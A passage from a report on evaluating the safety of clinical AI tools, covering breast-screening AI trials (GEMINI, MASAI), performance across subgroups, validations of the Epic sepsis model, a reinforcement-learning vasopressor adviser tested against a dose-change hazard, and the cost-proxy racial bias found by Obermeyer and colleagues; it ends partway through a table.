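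A flag helps only if the arbitrator agrees with it. In the London study, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 44 of 136 interval cancers (32.4%). After arbitration, 12 were still flagged (8.8%), compared with 8 for two human readers. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, including those whose cancer was found at the next screening round. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of these women, and in 36 the AI had marked only the wrong place. The arbitrators therefore had some reason to distrust the AI, but they also dismissed correct marks. The earlier evaluation of Mia found something similar in a simulation, where only 27 of the 111 interval cancers that Mia flagged would have stayed flagged after double reading.

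Arbitration therefore prevents much of the harm that the component's false alarms might do, but it also removes much of the benefit that its sensitivity might have brought. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than standard reading and saved work, but did not find cancers earlier.

### GEMINI: one live test and many simulations

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the Grampian team's next study, GEMINI. In 2023 the team tested Mia version 3 in a different role, as a safety net behind the two human readers. Everyone received normal double reading, and the readers could not see Mia's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with Mia's marks on them.

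This part was live and affected patients. Among 10,889 women, Mia flagged 1,345 whom the human readers had cleared. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and the other four were pre-invasive.

The researchers simulated the rest afterwards from Mia's stored outputs. In their main simulation, Mia replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need to come back. They then combined the simulated results with the live ones.

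| Change from standard double reading | Extra review (live) | Mia as second reader for normal screens (simulated) | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +10.4% | No change | +10.4% |
| Recall rate | +11.3% | −12.2% | −0.8% |
| Human reads, with one arbitrator | +6% | −37% | −31% |

The headline results come from the combined column. The extra cancers in it are real, but the steady recall rate and the saving in work depend on a simulation. Both assume that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that a machine would often be the only other check. The 31% saving also assumes one senior reader at each extra review. The live clinic used two or three, which would cut the saving to 25% or 19%.

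Even so, GEMINI measured how the clinic handled Mia's false flags, which neither an AUC nor the retrospective test could do. For each extra cancer found, Mia raised about 121 false flags, but the clinic recalled only four women without cancer, about the same yield as its ordinary recalls. The senior readers cleared most of the flags in under half a minute. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the reason was that the woman's earlier mammogram, which Mia does not use, looked the same. The safety of this arrangement depends on these readers as much as on Mia, and a centre with less experienced staff might get a different result.

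GEMINI did not test the hazard that the 2023 study had uncovered. The hospital knew that a scanner upgrade might alter Mia's behaviour, so it paused all changes to its scanners while GEMINI ran. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but the team had neither the time nor the permissions, so it used thresholds based on the older data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, somewhat more than in the earlier test.

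Many women did not get the extra check from Mia. An old IT system logged the mammogram operator out after 30 minutes without activity, and this fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia. Another 1,260 women had mammograms that Mia was not designed to read. All of these women still had two human readers, but a hospital that had already cut staff because of the AI would have had to find readers for them at short notice. Metrics calculated only on the images Mia read would not reflect this problem.

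The study also had no three-year follow-up for interval cancers when it was published. Without it, nobody could yet count the cancers that both Mia and the human readers had missed, or calculate the true sensitivity of either. Some of the 1,290 women whose flags the senior readers dismissed may since have developed symptoms. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, still did not recommend AI for the NHS breast programme when the results came out.

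### MASAI: counting the cancers that screening missed

The Swedish trial, MASAI, has that follow-up. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see Transpara's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided which women to recall.

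In the AI group, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the control group. But most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two, and if that reader relied too much on a low AI score, the missed cancers would appear later as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the outcomes over the next two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

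| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers, although news reports often describe the result as a 12% fall. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% less reading is a judgement for clinicians and the public, much like the choice of ADNEX's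 threshold.

The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it is a less direct measure of harm. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 or so would presumably have been detected at the next screening round or later, or would never have caused the woman any trouble. Finding a cancer of this last kind is overdiagnosis, which raises sensitivity while exposing the woman to treatment she did not need.

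An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The interval cancers also suggest benefit, with 75 invasive ones in the AI group against 89 in the control group, and 38 larger tumours against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as description only. MASAI covered one screening round. A second would help to settle the matter, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should be left to find next time.

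MASAI remains the strongest evidence here that a screening service can use such a component without making women less safe on average. It tested the software, threshold, radiologists and recall process together, and it measured an outcome close to the hazard. An AUC for Transpara could not have shown what would happen when a hospital removed most second readings.

But the result applies to the clinical system that the researchers tested. According to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the trial used one make of scanner and one AI product. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*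 compares it with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update made little difference.

### Dense breasts

Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer as well as hiding tumours. Marthe Larsen and colleagues at the Cancer Registry of Norway ran Transpara version 2.1 on 200,000 past examinations and divided the results into four density groups. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports, the AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense group to 0.857 in the densest. The rate of interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 examinations. (The article's summary calls the first pair of figures cancer detection rates,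 which they are not.)

The fall appeared only when the researchers counted interval cancers. For screen-detected cancers alone, performance did not differ significantly between the density groups. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* reports that 86.7% of these cancers received the top score in the least dense group and 93.3% in the densest. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would conclude that dense breasts posed no special problem, because the tumours that radiologists had missed would not be in the reference answers. The AUC of 0.95 in Grampian came from a test of this kind.

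The density groups are uncertain. In 18.5% of examinations, the software put a woman's left and right breasts in different groups. Anyone writing a rule to send women in the densest group for an extra scan would need to specify which breast's group to use when the two differ. The software also put 6.7% of Hologic examinations in the densest group, compared with 3.3% of Siemens ones, which may reflect differences between the women at each centre as well as between the machines.

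Women with extremely dense breasts may still be safer with AI support than without it. Hall reports that in MASAI, sensitivity for these women was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without it. Both figures are well below the averages for all women, so these women remain less safe than others. A safety case needs to compare subgroups with the average, to identify who needs another kind of protection, such as an MRI scan, and to compare results with and without the component, to help decide whether to install it.

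### Age, ethnicity and the size of the trials

The evidence on age and ethnicity is more limited, and the findings are mixed. Derek Nguyen and colleagues at Duke University ran a commercial product on the mammograms of 4,855 women, none of whom developed cancer in the next two years, so every flag was a false alarm. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer AI* reports that false alarms were more likely in Black women than in white women and less likely in Asian women. They were also more likely at ages 71 to 80 than at 51 to 60, and less likely at 41 to 50. Because none of the women had cancer, the study could not show whether the product missed more cancers in some groups than in others.

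Kelly and colleagues found that Google's model somewhat overestimated risk in the UK data for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at thresholds outside the range they used. The Duke result for Asian women was the reverse. The products differ, and "Asian" probably covers different populations in North Carolina and Britain, so a hospital cannot assume that either finding applies to its own product and patients.

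Kelly and colleagues saw no notable disparities overall among nearly 116,000 women, and the model's advantage over the first reader was clearest in women over 65. Among the exceptions were women of mixed ethnicity, for whom the model's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. Some of the comparisons, including this one, were based on little data. The group had 1,132 women, which means about 20 cancers at the study's average rate, so a different result for one woman may account for the whole gap.

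A group that is common in the clinic can also be overlooked because researchers rarely report results for it. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines women who had had breast surgery or who had the small metal clips that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy. Among 24,427 mammograms, the product's sensitivity was about 90% or higher with or without these features, but its false-positive rate was roughly double in the women who had them. These women would have more unnecessary tests, and if they were a small share of all patients, this would barely change the average specificity.

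The trials were not large enough to settle safety in such groups. Even with all 175 of its interval cancers, MASAI only just ruled out a 20% increase in their rate. A group making up a tenth of the women would have had about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without. With numbers that small, the true rate under AI could be anywhere from a third of the standard rate to more than double it. MASAI's finding that sensitivity improved across ages and breast densities is reassuring, but it does not exclude a serious problem in a small group. The MASAI researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so the trial provides no evidence about safety in different ethnic groups. GEMINI had 117 cancers, all from one region, and the women in the earlier Grampian study were mostly White.

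Retrospective studies can be larger, but they can still include too few cancers to assess performance in smaller subgroups. Warren and colleagues started with 50,000 women and checked 29 subgroups defined by features such as age, ethnicity and scanner. Twenty-five of these had fewer than 300 women with cancer, and the researchers could not analyse detailed ethnic groups at all. They recommend building test sets with extra cases from smaller groups, alongside sets that represent the whole population.

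The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that EDITH, a much larger UK trial of AI in breast screening, is recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches worlds largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million and its length at three years. If all of those women took part, and interval cancers were as common as in Google's UK data, the trial would record about 2,000 interval cancers. A group making up 5% of the women would have about 100. If those 100 were split evenly between AI and standard reading, the trial could rule out an increase of about 50% in the group's interval cancer rate, but not an increase of 20%.

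## Two sepsis tools: an alert judged by AUC and a treatment adviser tested against a named hazard

A breast screening model scores each mammogram once, but a sepsis model scores the same patient repeatedly, often every 15 minutes, and its warning helps only if it arrives before staff recognize the sepsis. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. But the usual metrics can make a late warning look as good as an early one.

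Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alert called the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had adequately tested it. Researchers at the University of York later studied a different kind of sepsis tool, which recommends drug doses, and started from a way it could injure a patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the software that holds the medical records of about half of US patients. Its sepsis model, released in 2018, uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses its own decision threshold. Epic suggested one between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6.

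Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at Michigan measured 0.63. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Scaled to 1,000 stays, their results at the threshold of 6 were these:

| | Per 1,000 hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
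| Patients flagged | 181 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 22 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics | 5 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag | 44 |

The model's sensitivity was therefore 33% and its PPV 12%, although it flagged 18% of all patients. An alert could most clearly have helped the five patients whose antibiotics were late. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

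Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that most need a good warning.

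Epic disputed the 2021 study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, without accusing Epic of a miscalculation. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built on that definition learns to predict cases that clinicians are about to notice anyway.

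### Credit for late alerts

Suppose a patient develops a fever at 8:00. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:30. The model's score rises from 3 to 9 at 11:00, partly because the record now contains those orders, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at noon. An evaluator who counts every score before noon would credit the model with detecting sepsis an hour early, but one who counts only the scores before the 10:00 blood culture order would record a miss.

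Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this choice matters. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis, using each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and then varying that time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
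| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are under stress. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. The model's scores from before those orders ranked patients no better than chance. A flag at that stage carried almost no information, since 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of patients overall.

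The model used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that some of the data the model relied on reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Part of the fall occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is evidently hard for any model with these data, and Epic's AUC fell more because the model relied on what clinicians had already done. The study covered one health system, but any system that records the times of orders can use its method.

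Even the formal definition may date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers now use, so an alert two hours before that point would still come five hours after they would have begun treatment.

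### The second version in four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 admissions and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. For comparison, the researchers used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each site.

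| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the original, whose AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also passed a timing test like Kamran's. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC dropped by no more than 0.03 at any site.

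As with the mammography machines, each site needed its own threshold. The AUC was highest at MetroHealth, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where the condition was more than three times as common.

The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the laboratory had returned a blood count, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. If none of them received a usable warning, the model flagged about 42% of all Michigan's patients with sepsis, rather than 60%. A hospital that relied on the alert would need another way to protect people who arrive already very ill.

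### Patients whom the average misrepresents

The AUC also depends on which patients are being compared. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England, without showing staff its scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance.

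About two-thirds of those encounters were emergency visits by people who went home the same day or soon after. Most were at very low risk, so the model could easily rank a patient with sepsis above them. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75. The model also ranked sicker patients less well. Its AUC was 0.95 for patients triage nurses had marked as less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate attention.

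Age has a different effect. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version Epic supplies, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
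| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |
| All | 31,951 | 1,049 | 0.86 | 62% | 88% |

The model had its highest AUC in young adults but missed 35 of the 54 who had sepsis. Most of their scores stayed below 25, as we would expect if youth itself lowers the score. With only 54 cases, the true sensitivity could be from about 23% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the figure for the oldest group. A lower threshold for younger patients would probably find more of the cases with few extra false alerts, because so few young people currently set off the alert.

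Older patients, by contrast, accounted for about three-fifths of the false alarms but only a quarter of the stays. The model flagged roughly a third of older patients.

Results varied much less by sex and race. Sensitivity ranged from 57% to 63% across the racial groups that Tuttle and colleagues compared. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the groups' different rates of sepsis. Those rates may explain why the model treats a 25-year-old differently, but they do not make a missed case less dangerous. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, cite the Epic model's uneven results as one reason to search automatically for subgroups in which a model performs poorly.

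### Alert burden as a hazard

A single false sepsis alert usually does little harm compared with the benefit of catching a deadly illness, but many false alerts can be dangerous. If seven alerts in eight are false, nurses and doctors may start to dismiss them without looking, and then a patient with sepsis can go untreated although the model flagged the case correctly. Kamran and colleagues point out that staff may also give antibiotics to people who do not need them, or spend time on flagged patients while an unflagged one deteriorates.

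In Dutta and colleagues' results, a threshold of 9 balanced sensitivity and specificity best. At that threshold, the model would have found 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. These results imply about 220 false alarms a day across the nine hospitals. If each took five minutes to rule out, staff would spend 18 hours a day on them. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and no threshold brought the PPV above 50%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting a target of 60%.

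Those figures count each patient once, but the score can cross the threshold many times during a stay. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 when they counted patients and 0.62 when they counted predictions. The usual method is to count patients, using the highest score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, they restricted this to the eight hours before onset, which ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else they used the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

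This second method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight hours. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over the same period. Their model was trained locally, and Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, which probably made the ranking harder. Neither approach gives a single correct AUC, but the hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences.

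Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated that rule, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alarm can silence a later, correct one. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, because a nurse who has just checked a patient may keep a closer eye on them. But if the nurse decides at 9:00 that the alert is false and the patient deteriorates at 14:00, the rule blocks the warning that staff need. Silencing alerts changes the component, so the hospital needs to test the alerts that staff will see.

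### Whether the alerts save lives

None of these evaluations measured deaths prevented. Dutta and colleagues report that only one study has suggested that the Epic model improves outcomes. It compared a hospital before and after the alert was introduced, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues distrust the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. When a hospital starts a campaign against sepsis, its doctors are likely to diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the alert did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

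Other products have better evidence. A randomised trial of a different sepsis predictor found shorter hospital stays and fewer in-hospital deaths. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of prospective impact studies among the main obstacles to using these models in clinics.

### A treatment adviser scored by estimated survival

Once sepsis leads to shock, doctors give fluids into a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Nobody has established the best doses. In 2018 a team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from the records of intensive-care patients. The team could not try the policy's doses on patients, so it scored the policy by estimating what patients' survival would have been with those doses.

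Yan Jia, then a doctoral student at York, worked with her supervisors, Ibrahim Habli of the AMLAS team and the doctor Tom Lawton, and other colleagues to examine a model closely related to the AI Clinician. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes how they adapted an earlier published model that recommends the same two treatments.

The model learns by reinforcement, searching for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Every four hours it takes in 47 facts about the patient, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. It picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. It earns 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 if not. Along the way it gains or loses smaller amounts as organ function and lactate change.

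To score the finished policy, the team used past records to build a statistical model of how patients change from one step to the next. They used it to estimate what would have happened under the policy's doses, then added up the rewards, giving later ones less weight. On this metric, the policy scored 10.9, much better than the 7.16 for the doctors' actual decisions.

### From a hazard to a dose limit

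The York team also asked how the advice could hurt a patient. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the treatment process, using a list of prompts to ask what would happen if a step were missed, done when it should not be, done late or done incorrectly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a late dose and a sudden change in dose.

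They focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Doctors normally adjust vasopressors gradually, because the most common one, norepinephrine, acts and wears off within minutes. A sharp cut in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, a sharp increase can cause dangerously high pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and either change can lead to a stroke.

The team worked backwards from this hazard and found 19 possible causes. Many, such as a kink in the line or a nurse's arithmetic error, had nothing to do with AI. One was that a doctor might accept a sharp change because they trusted the machine. Five were in the model's design, including a crude reward and too little information about the patient's condition.

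From these the team wrote a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". To measure this, they counted the patients whose vasopressor dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one four-hour step to the next. That is a very large change, since doctors usually consider any dose above 0.5 high. In AMLAS terms, the team had turned a hazard into a testable model requirement.

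The original policy failed badly, so the team retrained the model with two main changes. They added the change from the previous dose as an input and penalized recommendations that moved the dose by more than 0.75.

| | Patients with a sudden large change, of 2,160 | Share | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 60 | 3% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Retrained policy | 170 | 8% | 8.07 |

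Retraining eliminated 77.5% of the cases, but also about three-quarters of the model's estimated advantage over the doctors. A developer who compared only the rewards would therefore have kept the policy that made sudden changes in a third of patients.

The lost reward may not have been real. Doctors made sudden changes in only 3% of patients, so the records contain little evidence about what follows them, and the estimated reward for a policy that makes them in 35% depends heavily on guesswork. Measuring how often the policy makes sudden changes requires much less guesswork, because anyone can count them directly in the recommendations. This is a strong argument for basing metrics on hazards, because this metric was both more closely related to the possible injury and easier to trust.

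### How far the dose limit protects patients

Jia considers the requirement met, but this is questionable because the retrained policy still made sudden changes in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. "Close to clinician practice" has no numerical limit, so the team could decide that 8% was close enough after seeing the result. Agreeing on a limit in advance, with an intensive-care doctor's reasons for it, would have made the evidence stronger.

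The metric also misses some large dose changes. The model's five vasopressor levels correspond to typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the highest level counts as sudden, but a jump from 0.04 to the highest level is a change of 0.746, just under the 0.75 limit, and does not count. The penalty also starts at 0.75, so it does not discourage this jump. Jia reports that dose changes looked more reasonable overall after retraining, so the model does not seem to have recommended many such jumps, but a second count with a lower limit would show whether it did.

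Controlling one hazard can also make another worse. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a large dose increase at once, and a model trained to avoid large changes may recommend it too late. The team also listed late and wrong doses as hazards, but the comparison covers only sudden dose changes. It also pools the 2,160 test patients into one group.

Above all, no patient received a dose on the retrained model's advice. The records contain only the consequences of the doctors' doses, and counting the model's recommendations doesn't show what a doctor would do with them. The team planned for this by designing a workflow in which the doctor writes down a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A later trial could therefore count how often the advice turned a good decision into a bad one.

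### A requirement of the same kind for the alert

Hospitals could judge a sepsis alert in the same way. The hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody has begun to treat it. Hospitals might require the alert to flag at least half of these patients while treatment can still start early, and require that staff check no more than ten flagged patients for each untreated case they find. Both limits would have to hold for young adults as well as for the old. These figures are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones. The original Epic model would have failed the second limit at Michigan, where staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each untreated case they found.

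A hospital can measure most of this by running the alert silently for a few months, as Mass General Brigham did, and comparing the time of each flag with the time of the first order. The hardest part is finding patients whom everyone missed. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of sepsis requires orders for a culture and for antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case, and a flag for that patient counts as a false alarm. To find such patients, doctors would have to review the records of people who died or deteriorated without a diagnosis of sepsis, including some whom the model never flagged.

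## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

A reference answer that depends on what doctors did, as in the sepsis studies, can bias a model against a group of patients whom doctors overlook more often than others. The best-known example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with long-term illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, but health systems used it to judge how much care the patient needed. Cost was a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one people care about.

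### How the score chose patients

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor, in the hope of preventing crises. Places are expensive, so health systems use models to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The large academic hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its care-management programme, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients,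 all insured, between 2013 and 2015.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was about equally well calibrated for cost in Black and White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than White patients with the same score. Their diabetes was less well controlled, by a margin that earlier research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

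Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

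To estimate how the gap affected selection, the researchers simulated a score without it. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### A subgroup check that would have passed

A careful developer might well have tested this score separately for Black and White patients, and it would have passed a calibration check on cost in both groups. A larger test set would only have made that result look more certain. Selection rates would also have looked reassuring, since Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those put forward. Leaving race out of the inputs did not remove the gap between the groups, because the gap came from training the model to predict cost instead of illness.

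Splitting results by subgroup can show that a model predicts its reference outcome badly for some patients, but not that the outcome itself means different things for different patients. So before anyone interprets the metrics, someone has to show that the same value of the outcome reflects about the same need in every group. In *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from the case, that a target needs a clinical justification and should not be chosen just because it is convenient or easy to predict.

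One way to test a proxy is to compare groups of patients with the same proxy value on a second measure that is closer to the need. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with chronic conditions and laboratory results. The second measure can have a milder version of the same fault. A chronic condition enters the record only when someone diagnoses it, so if more Black patients went undiagnosed, the true gap was wider than the recorded gap of one condition. Instruments can also be less accurate for some groups. Lee and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, whose errors vary with patients' race. A model trained on their readings could reproduce the errors and still score well.

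Starting from the hazard would have exposed the problem earlier. The hazard is that a very ill patient gets no help managing several diseases. A safety requirement written for that hazard would refer to illness, so a test against cost would not address it.

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and were supposed to provide a second check on the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors' judgement corrected little of the score's error, perhaps because they mostly considered the patients whom the score brought to their attention.

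The study measured who got help but did not count injuries. It also did not test how well the programme worked, so it cannot show how many Black patients became sicker because they were not given a place. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a documented effect on the allocation of care, and reserve "documented patient harm" for evidence of a consequence such as a delayed diagnosis or exclusion from beneficial care.

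### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows the share of each outcome found in the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
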